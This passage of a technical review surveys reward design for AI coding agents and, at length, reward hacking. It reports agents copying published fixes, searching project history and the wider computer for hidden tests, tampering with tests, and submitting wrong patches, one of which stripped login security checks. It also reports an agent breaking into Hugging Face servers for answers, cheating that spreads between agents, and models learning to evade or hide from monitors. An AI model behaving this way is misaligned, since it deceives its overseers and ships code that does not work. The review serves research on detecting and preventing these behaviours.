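Running the hidden tests after every edit would normally slow training down. SWE-MILE therefore keeps a second copy of each environment, repeats every edit there and runs the tests while the agent keeps working in the first copy. The agent never sees the results. In one training run, repeating the edits and running the tests happened about four times per attempt and took about nine seconds each time, but the overlap with the agent's work reduced the extra waiting to about two seconds per attempt.

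This works because the same edits to the same starting files usually produce the same result in a closed container, which isn't true of a live website.

### Breaking a test and repairing it

Suppose the Django username bug has two fail-to-pass tests, one for each validator class, and 100 pass-to-pass tests. The agent fixes the ASCII pattern, then breaks ten existing tests with a stray edit. It undoes that edit and then fixes the Unicode pattern.

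| Turn | Action | Change in potential | Credit with later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search lists `validators.py` | +0.010 | +0.045 |
| 2 | Opens the file | +0.040 | +0.071 |
| 3 | Repairs the ASCII pattern | +0.100 | +0.114 |
| 4 | Breaks ten existing tests | −0.030 | −0.008 |
| 5 | Undoes the stray edit | +0.030 | +0.048 |
| 6 | Repairs the Unicode pattern | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| 7 | Submits | 0 | 0 |

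The changes in potential add up to 0.25, exactly as they would without the stray edit. Breaking and repairing the tests cancels out.

Backward credit makes the cancellation less exact. If an edit lowers the potential by x and the agent undoes it on the next turn, the edit receives −x plus 0.2 × 0.9 × x, or −0.82x. It also receives a share of any later progress. The edit on turn 4 would get −0.025 by itself, but the repair on turn 6 adds 0.016, which removes most of the penalty. If turn 6 had repaired both patterns at once, the credit for breaking the tests would have been positive, about +0.008.

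This is less serious than it looks, because a harmless turn in the same place would have received about +0.032 in that case, so breaking the tests would still carry a penalty of 0.82x by comparison. Over many attempts, training should favor leaving the tests alone. But in any one attempt, backward credit also rewards pointless turns that happen to come shortly before a repair.

### Does the design prevent reward hacking?

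Cui and colleagues say that rewards based on potential differences naturally prevent reward hacking. The design does block the two tricks they describe, which are rereading relevant files and breaking code to repair it. It also keeps the navigation reward small, so an agent that opens every file in the repository can earn at most 0.05 for navigation.

The protection is weaker in Cui and colleagues' second use of the method, where an agent writes a whole repository from a specification. The potential there is the number of passing tests, with each additional test worth 0.1. Because one edit can affect hundreds of tests, they cap the reward for a single turn at 0.3 (three repaired tests) and the penalty at 0.6 (six broken tests). An agent that breaks ten tests in one edit therefore loses only 0.6. If it then repairs them over four turns, in groups of three, three, three and one, it gains 1.0.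 The net gain is 0.4, although the code is no better than before.

Two other features make this loop hard to exploit. When the agent makes several edits in a row to the same files, the system usually tests only the last one and divides the net change equally among them, so a break and its repair can cancel out. The edit that breaks the tests also ends up with negative credit, even after the repairs pass some credit back to it. Cui and colleagues don't report any agent exploiting this loop, but because of the limits, the step rewards no longer cancel as they do in the theory.

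The classical guarantee doesn't apply to bug fixing either. SWE-MILE never sets the final potential to zero, so the agent keeps up to 0.25 for partial progress even if the attempt fails. Suppose the agent can choose between an edit that is certain to repair one of two failing tests and a rewrite that solves the task with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. If only the outcome counted, the rewrite would be better for any q above zero. With SWE-MILE, the edit earns 0.1 and the rewrite earns 1.2q on average, so the edit is better whenever q is below 8.3%. A weak model working on hard bugs will often have a chance of success that low.

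Keeping this reward lets the model learn from good turns in failed attempts. In a group of 16 attempts with one success, each failure has an outcome advantage of −0.07. An edit that repairs half the failing tests adds 0.1, so the update encourages it even though the attempt failed. If half the group succeeds, each failure has an advantage of −0.53, and the added 0.1 makes little difference.

Even a perfect guarantee would only preserve the best strategy for the reward the designer chose. SWE-MILE gets its verification potential from the same hidden tests that decide the outcome, so a patch that passes those tests without fixing the bug also earns step rewards. If a correct fix fails the tests, the agent loses both the outcome reward and the step rewards for verification. The list of relevant files comes from one fix, so an agent that fixes the bug in other files may earn less for navigation.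 Cui and colleagues do block edits to protected test files, undo them and penalize the agent for trying.

### Partial credit for passed tests

The potential that an agent keeps at the end is a form of partial credit. Some methods for short programs use partial credit directly. For example, VeRPO (January 2026) rewards a program for each test it passes instead of giving a single pass or fail.

Counting tests equally can be misleading, because a task may have many easy tests and only one that checks the hard part. According to Cui and colleagues, VeRPO adjusts the reward for test difficulty and the density of passed tests, so the number of tests distorts the reward less. SWE-MILE has no such adjustment within each group of tests. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that two states can have the same potential even if one is much closer to a working repair.

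VeRPO was designed for single functions. On a long repository task, partial credit at the end would still give every turn the same reward. SWE-MILE uses similar test results but gives most of the credit to the turn that changed them.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Another way to credit single turns, which needs no definition of progress, is to compare attempts that reach the same state and then take different actions. Their later results show which action was better. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called GiGPO. GiGPO keeps GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and adds a second comparison among all actions taken from the same state. The second comparison scores each action by the reward that follows it, discounted for the number of steps in between.

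The GiGPO paper gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, an agent on a page of search results opens the second item, finds it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it goes from the same page to the next page of results and never finds the product. GiGPO compares the three choices the agent made on the page common to both attempts.

The wrong click still gets some credit because it was part of a successful attempt. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GraphGPO, which merges all attempts at a task into one map of states. GraphGPO finds the shortest known route from each state to success, even if the route combines parts of different attempts, and scores each action by how far from success it leaves the agent. The table applies both methods to the shop example, with a discount of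 0.9 per step.

| Choice on the results page | GiGPO advantage | GraphGPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First item, then buys it | +0.91 | +1.35 |
| Second item, then goes back | +0.48 | −0.32 |
| Next page, never finds the product | −1.39 | −1.03 |

GiGPO encourages the wrong click because the agent later recovered, while GraphGPO discourages it because it led away from the product. GraphGPO can also credit a good step in a failed attempt if another attempt succeeded from there. Cheng, He and colleagues found that early in training on ALFWorld, a simulated household, 22.0% of steps in failed attempts made progress and 65.3% of steps in successful attempts did not.

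Both methods work well when states recur often. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The model succeeded in 66.3% of familiar rooms after training with GRPO, 86.3% with GiGPO and 88.6% with GraphGPO.

Neither method helps when every attempt fails, because no route to success is known. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 household groups and 14 of 16 shopping groups. Fan, Zheng and colleagues address this by using a general-purpose model to judge whether each step made progress, which raised the GRPO result to 90.0%. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying gets low scores and searching gets high ones. Comparing all steps with each other would teach the agent to browse more and buy less, so their method compares each purchase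 only with other purchases, and likewise for other kinds of action.

### Why matching states is hard in software

Two software agents are rarely in the same state, whereas two household agents standing in the same kitchen are in much the same state. A software agent's state includes every file in the repository and everything the agent has read, so once two agents make slightly different edits, they may never reach the same state again, even if both edits are correct. GraphGPO gives no step credit to a state that appears only once, so most turns would get only the ordinary outcome advantage.

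A designer can get more matches by describing states less precisely. To test both methods on software, Cui and colleagues reduced each state to the number of passing tests of each kind, the relevant files that had appeared in searches and those the agent had opened. But different situations can then look the same. An agent that has repaired only the ASCII validator and one that has repaired only the Unicode validator both pass one of the two tests that originally failed, but they need different edits next. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes the general problem of comparing decisions by agents that have made different progress.

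Other methods use looser matching. *STAPO* (2026) groups observations by similarity when they are free text. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares each step of a failed attempt with the steps of a successful one and gives credit for a close match. It credits each step of the successful attempt only once, so an agent can't earn more by repeating it. This method scored 93.7% on ALFWorld and 74.8% on WebShop, compared with GiGPO's published results of 86.7% and 65.0%.

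This method also needs at least one success, and Xu and colleagues didn't test it on software. Text similarity can be misleading in code, since a correct edit and a wrong one may differ by a single character.

### How the methods compare on software

Cui and colleagues used each method to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python tasks, with 16 attempts per task and up to 200 turns per attempt. The table shows success rates averaged over four tries at each benchmark task, and the average number of turns on SWE-bench Verified.

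| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| Gated step rewards | 57.9% | 34.1% | 107.4 |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 34.7% | 93.5 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9% | 35.1% | 91.4 |
| SWE-TRACE, with a rubric for each task | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

SWE-MILE beat GRPO by 5.6 points on Verified, or about 28 of the 500 tasks, and by 5.4 points on Pro. It also kept attempts short, while GRPO's grew by more than 40%. An agent that padded its attempts to collect step rewards would probably have needed more turns, so the short attempts are indirect evidence against that kind of hacking.

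GiGPO improved on GRPO by 20 points in the household task but by almost nothing on Verified, which fits the explanation that useful matches are rare in repositories. SWE-MILE's advantage doesn't seem to come only from extra information, because GiGPO and GraphGPO defined their states with the same intermediate test results and lists of relevant files as SWE-MILE.

Cui and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves and may not have gotten the best results from some of them. They reconstructed the gated method and SWE-TRACE from the papers, used an existing language model as SWE-TRACE's judge instead of training one, and designed the simplified states for GiGPO and GraphGPO. For each method, they report the best of several saved versions, which favors runs with erratic scores, and they give no error ranges. Their GRPO result looks fair, however, because Hou and colleagues reached a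 similar score training the same model with GRPO.

Cui and colleagues also removed parts of SWE-MILE one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.8% | 39.3% |
| GRPO advantage for the outcome | 62.7% | 38.2% |
| Only a shell, without special search and edit tools | 62.2% | 38.6% |
| No reward for finding files | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| No backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% |
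| No reward for test results | 60.7% | 35.8% |
| No progress rewards at all | 59.4% | 34.7% |

The test results contribute more than the file searches, especially on Pro. Rewarding the agent only for finding files was still slightly better than giving no progress reward. Backward credit makes the cancellation less exact, but it adds 2.4 points on Verified, so it also seems to help the model learn.

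The last row doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of progress rewards. If an agent passes the tests but runs out of turns before submitting, the full method gives it an outcome reward equal to the share of turns the agent used before first passing. An agent that first passes on turn 50 of 200 gets 0.25. The version without progress rewards gives 0.6 in every such case, so a small part of the difference may come from this rule.

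The weights also need tuning. Results improved and then got worse as Cui and colleagues increased the weight of either potential. Too much weight on test results did the most damage. Cui and colleagues suspect that strong progress rewards discourage exploration. An agent might avoid a large rewrite that temporarily breaks many tests, even if the rewrite is the only way to fully repair the code. Under the classical theory, no weight could change the best strategy, although a bad weight could still slow learning.

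The method also improved whole-repository generation, where Cui and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model. On NL2Repo-Bench, SWE-MILE scored 33.1%, compared with 28.0% for GRPO and 30.9% for SWE-TRACE. On a second benchmark, Doc2Repo, it scored 54.7%, compared with 51.3% for GRPO. Measuring progress used much more computing time there, since each test run took about five minutes and Cui and colleagues used four extra copies of the environment for every attempt.

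None of these bug-fixing results show that progress rewards help when a model never succeeds. Before each update, Cui and colleagues discard every bug-fixing group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, then try some of those tasks again later. SWE-MILE therefore improves what the model learns from groups with both successes and failures, but it doesn't use progress on bugs that every attempt in the group fails to fix. The starting model already solved about half of SWE-bench Verified. With a model as weak as the one that Sun and colleagues trained, this filter would discard almost every group.

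## When the final tests are gamed

Gates and progress rewards both depend on the final tests, so any flaw in the tests affects both. If an agent passes the tests without doing the work, a strict gate also lets its step rewards through, and SWE-MILE, the progress-reward method of Cui and colleagues, rewards the turns on which the agent cheated.

Suppose an agent working on the Django username bug finds the developers' published fix on turn 6 and copies it on turn 7. All the failing tests now pass, so SWE-MILE gives turn 7 a step reward of 0.2. Turn 6 receives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036 through backward credit. An outcome reward alone would have encouraged every turn equally, but progress rewards give extra encouragement to the two turns that make up the shortcut. Methods that keep easy rewards from outweighing the hard one don't help either, because the hard reward is the test result, and the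 copied fix passes the tests.

The copied patch in this example is correct, but the agent has learned to look for existing fixes, which won't help it with a new bug. In other cases, the patch is wrong but still passes the tests.

### Which shortcuts go with passing

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) describes an automated review of Qwen-Turbo's training attempts. The team had removed later changes from each project's history and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it, but the review still found seven kinds of suspicious behavior.

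| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a finished fix | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Choosing a patch by guessing how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
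| Changing how the tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| All attempts | | 59.99% |

Only the first two were associated with a higher pass rate than average, and only retrieving a finished fix made much difference. Even retrieving a fix correlated only weakly with passing (0.054, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and it occurred in only about 5% of the attempts that passed. A rare shortcut is still dangerous because it can spread during training if it works.

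Agents may tamper mostly on hard tasks, after honest attempts have failed, which could explain the low pass rates for tampering. The comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty, so it can't show that tampering lowers an agent's chances. Some of the categories are also broad. One example of test tampering is an agent that added its own test file to Django's test directory after noting that the tests needed no changes. That breaks a rule, but many programmers would do the same to reproduce a bug.

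### How often tests accept wrong fixes

Rajan audited the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using patches that a language model wrote to pass the tests without solving the issue. A task counts as hackable if at least one patch passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference patch on some input. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Model writing the patches | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
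|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown any of the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure, because a patch that differs only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The last row is closest to training, where an agent doesn't see the reference patch, but the model in that row still saw the tests its patch had to pass. The rates also depend on the attacker, so tests that look safe against one model may not be safe against a better one.

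The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Rajan later found that three of its 14 "hackable" tasks had passed only because the model submitted the real fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5, when asked for a wrong patch that would pass and not shown the reference patch, returned the real fix in 31% of the cases that passed. For a small bug, the real fix may be the easiest way to pass the tests, though the model may also have remembered it from training.

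Rajan then checked the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, which consists of attempts that passed their tests. Of 873 patches from this set, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix on an input the issue describes. A language model reviewed those differences and classified 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong fixes. The figure could be between 6.4% and 10.5% when a second model's verdicts are included. The same kind of check found 5.4% wrong fixes in data from R2E-Gym, another training set, and 2.3% in a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. No person labeled any of these cases.

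Some of the wrong fixes were blatant. One checked for the random numbers used in a test and returned stored answers, and another removed the security checks from a login service. But seven of the nine in Nvidia's data were incomplete repairs or broke something else, which can happen without any attempt to exploit the tests. All of them earned full reward, so training doesn't distinguish exploits from honest mistakes.

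Models seem to submit wrong patches less often than the tests would allow. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, an attack found loopholes in 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan's review of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That is a minimum, because the review required a demonstrated difference on a stated requirement and agreement among several model verdicts. *TestJack*, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. The two audits used different attempts and standards of proof, but the gap is so large that the true rate remains very uncertain.

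It is also unclear how much harm a few wrong rewards do. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python problems in which training with leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.20 points. Short problems leave little room for the searching and tampering that the Qwen Team saw in repositories, so the effect could be larger on repository tasks.

### Looking for an answer that isn't there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether current models look for the answer even when they can't find it. The tasks were 20 changes to the Linux kernel, the video library FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed later changes from each project's history and blocked the network. The agents could read files but not edit them, and each model tried every task three times.

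Gui ranked the attempts to find the answer according to how far they strayed from normal work. The mildest was looking in the project's history for changes made after the task's starting point. Searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted work was more serious, and searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests was the most serious. Gui didn't count ordinary browsing of the history or remembering a fix from training.

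Nearly all of the eight models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM series, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax, tried at least one of these, mostly on hard tasks. None of them tried any on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline and met the criteria on only one task, a build failure. Gui considers this ordinary engineering because inspecting the installed packages is part of the repair.

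Gui believes the models learned this behavior in training environments that leaked the answers. The study can't confirm that, because it compares finished models without varying their training. The Qwen Team's results make Gui's explanation plausible, because a growing share of their model's successes relied on shortcuts when they trained it without a monitor. Gui chose tasks at the edge of what models can solve, where the models tried this most often. The study also didn't include OpenAI's or Qwen's models.

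Blocking access keeps shortcuts from working, but models may still try them. Gui cites audits in which models kept trying shortcuts after the network was turned off, and in which instructions naming the forbidden sources reduced the attempts.

AI companies have reported similar behavior in their own models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites two cases. The first comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, and involved cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test data. In the second, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Reward hacking in training is a suggested but unconfirmed explanation for the break-in.

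### Effects on other behavior

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also misbehave elsewhere. The best-known evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments, taken from Anthropic's real training, where those methods worked.

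The model learned to cheat and also became more willing to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, although the training had not rewarded either. Ordinary safety training on chats improved its behavior in chats but not in all agent tasks. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the other misbehavior largely disappeared, perhaps because cheating no longer meant breaking a rule.

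In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found much weaker effects. They first taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it in coding environments that allowed cheating. They measured the result with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

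The original model's cheating rate on short programming tasks of this kind rose from 3% to 38%. Two versions trained on the principles also learned to cheat, reaching 52% and 13%. Continuing to reward the principles in separate conversations didn't reduce the cheating. But serious misalignment in answers to general questions stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training, and harmful actions in simulated workplace scenarios rose only slightly.

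The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results diverge. Anthropic used its own models and training environments, while Khursheed and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 50 steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. Together, they suggest that learning to cheat can lead to broader misbehavior but doesn't always.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained the two versions on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the original tests before grading so that editing them earned no reward. Afterward, both versions cheated less on contradictory tasks from real repositories. The improvement may have appeared there because the training tasks were also repairs in real repositories.

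Other measures got worse. On the short programming tasks, one version's rate stayed at 0.5% while the other's rose to 6.4%. On a set of mostly written tasks with exploitable grading rules, the first version's rate rose from 23% to 30%. Both versions also lied more often under pressure (from 18.6% to 25.2% and from 18.2% to 22.7%). Each version had only one run of this training, so some of these changes could be due to chance. Still, the results give no reason to assume that blocking one form of cheating makes a model more honest in general.

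Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated on programming problems. They then gave other models examples of the code that had passed. With ten examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4%. Cheating also spread through shared memory and written plans. Having an agent review the code reduced cheating, but reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions too.

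### A monitor for the whole attempt

The hidden tests check only the final code, so they can't detect that an agent copied the fix. The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that checks the commands, network requests, opened files and edits from the whole attempt against a list of known shortcuts. Each entry describes the evidence to look for, the information that might have leaked and how to respond. When an attempt matches an entry, the training program penalizes the tokens involved in the shortcut.

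At regular intervals during training, an AI reviewer examines a sample of recent attempts, weighted toward those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new shortcut that keeps recurring, the team adds it to the list for the next round.

The table compares Qwen-Turbo trained without and with the monitor. A clean pass is one that doesn't trigger the monitor. The last column is the sum of the other two.

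| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes with a flagged shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The monitor nearly eliminated the shortcuts on its list. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of attempts that used one, whether or not they passed, fell from 51.5% to 2.1%. The model trained without the monitor had a higher ordinary pass rate on all three benchmarks, so someone who looked only at that rate would have preferred it.

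The 20-point gain in clean passes may overstate how much better the model became at repairing bugs. Without the monitor, the model may have used shortcuts on some tasks it could have solved honestly, and the clean score counts those as failures. Its honest success rate could therefore be anywhere from 40.2% to 68.8%, a range that includes the monitored model's 60.5%.

A second problem is that the evaluation uses the training monitor to decide which passes are clean. A shortcut that isn't on the list goes unpunished in training and counts as a clean pass in the evaluation. Adding new shortcuts to the list reduces this problem, but the reviewer can miss some. A more convincing test would use a separate monitor, or an environment like Gui's with no answer to find.

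### Choosing how to respond to a flagged attempt

Wong and colleagues compared several ways of using a monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B on short programming problems with a flaw that let the model replace the tests. The model earned 0.5 points for code that ran and 3 more for passing the tests. One kind of monitor was a language model that judged the answer. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. They ran each set-up ten times.

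Subtracting points whenever the monitor flagged an answer did not stop most runs from learning to cheat, even though the monitors had been accurate before training. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes worked at least as well, despite similar or lower accuracy. A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of cheating each time, and training makes those kinds more common.

Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, makes its mistakes at random and subtracts 3 points from each answer it flags. Cheating then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of passing earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points. By the same calculation, cheating earns more once the monitor's accuracy drops below 82.5%. A real monitor's accuracy can fall below that level during training if the model shifts toward kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

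Penalizing a model for cheating can also teach it to hide the cheating. In these experiments, small or infrequent penalties had little effect, while large ones reduced cheating but could damage the model. With the largest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave wrong answers almost every time.

An alternative is to drop flagged attempts from training, so that the model learns nothing from them. When a probe did the flagging, this kept the probe reliable during training, but in some runs the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Dropping attempts flagged by a language model judge brought no benefit. Using a stronger judge helped more. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained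 with Qwen3 235B.

Easier problems also reduced cheating, even without a monitor. When the model could initially solve about 20% of the training problems, all the unmonitored runs learned to cheat. When it could solve about half, only 60% of the runs did, and cheating appeared about 70 steps later on average.

The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain this. In a group of 16, an attempt that passes by cheating gets an advantage of +3.87 if no other attempt passes, but +0.88 if eight others pass honestly. Sparse rewards therefore make reward hacking worse, because training reinforces a successful shortcut most strongly on tasks the model can't yet solve.

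Wong and colleagues found no method that fully stopped cheating without hurting performance. They tested one small model that answered in a single step, without a repository, so the best settings may differ for software agents. The Qwen Team's monitor has an advantage with software agents, because an agent that searches for a published fix leaves a record of its commands, while a single answer contains only the finished code.

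### Filtering tasks and repairing tests

Besides using a monitor to handle shortcuts after they happen, developers can remove faulty tasks beforehand, as the Qwen Team did with its AI judge. In one task from PlasmaPy, a physics library, the agent must fix an import error that occurs when an optional package is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations. The judge got better at spotting such mismatches when the team showed it examples and the reference patch.

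Repairing a task keeps it available for training, but language models often write bad repairs. Rajan had a language model write tests to reject known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result also rejected the reference patch. A language-model judge could not replace running the tests. In one round, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed, but running the tests on the reference patch and the wrong patches confirmed only one.

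Results improved when Rajan accepted a new test only if the reference patch passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. It is a practical way to close known loopholes, though each test targets a particular wrong patch and other wrong patches may still pass.

Careful human repair also leaves gaps. In the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, Rajan found loopholes in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One accepted patch was a table of the exact test inputs. Rajan added tests that rejected the wrong patches for all 23 tasks.

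### Evaluating a whole repository

Fixed tests are harder to write when an agent builds an entire project from a description. A complete set might need hundreds of tests, and two good projects can organize their code in different ways. The Qwen Team instead used an agent to evaluate the finished project. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, inspects and runs the code, and gives an overall score.

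The team tested this on 104 tasks from NL2Repo-Bench. For each task, the evaluator scored up to four projects written by different models, and the team compared its ranking with the results of the benchmark's own tests. Early versions had several problems:

- They read the code without running it, or tested single functions in projects that didn't start.
- They fixed bugs in the project before scoring it.
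- They ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones.
- They made excuses for failures.

When told to run tests, the evaluator picked the best project 57.9% of the time. Three more revisions of its instructions raised this to 67.4%. A fifth version, with much more detailed rules, lowered it to 59.6%, apparently because the evaluator couldn't follow them all. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best evaluator, reaching 70.4% with the fourth version, but it still chose a weaker project about 30% of the time, though often one close to the best.

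How much these mistakes matter depends on how the evaluator's scores are used. An evaluator that selects examples for a model to imitate mainly has to reject bad projects. Reinforcement learning requires a correct ranking of all the projects and scores that differ clearly even when every project is poor.

The team first tried the easier use, training a model to imitate projects that had scored at least 8. They tested the model with network access off so that it couldn't download an existing package instead of writing one.

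| Training examples | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All examples | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Selection added 1.9 points when the number of examples was the same. Using all the examples worked slightly better but took more training, so the evaluator is most useful when computing time is limited.

This experiment doesn't show whether the evaluator would stay reliable during reinforcement learning, where a model could learn to exploit its mistakes over thousands of attempts. The team saw such exploitation in web design. When a judge scored pages from their code and screenshots, the model learned to write increasingly long code to raise its score. When the judging was instead based on operating the page in a browser, the results were better and the code stayed about the same length. Running the software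 prevents some ways of inflating the score, but an evaluator for a whole repository has to choose what to run, and a model in training could learn which parts the evaluator usually doesn't check.
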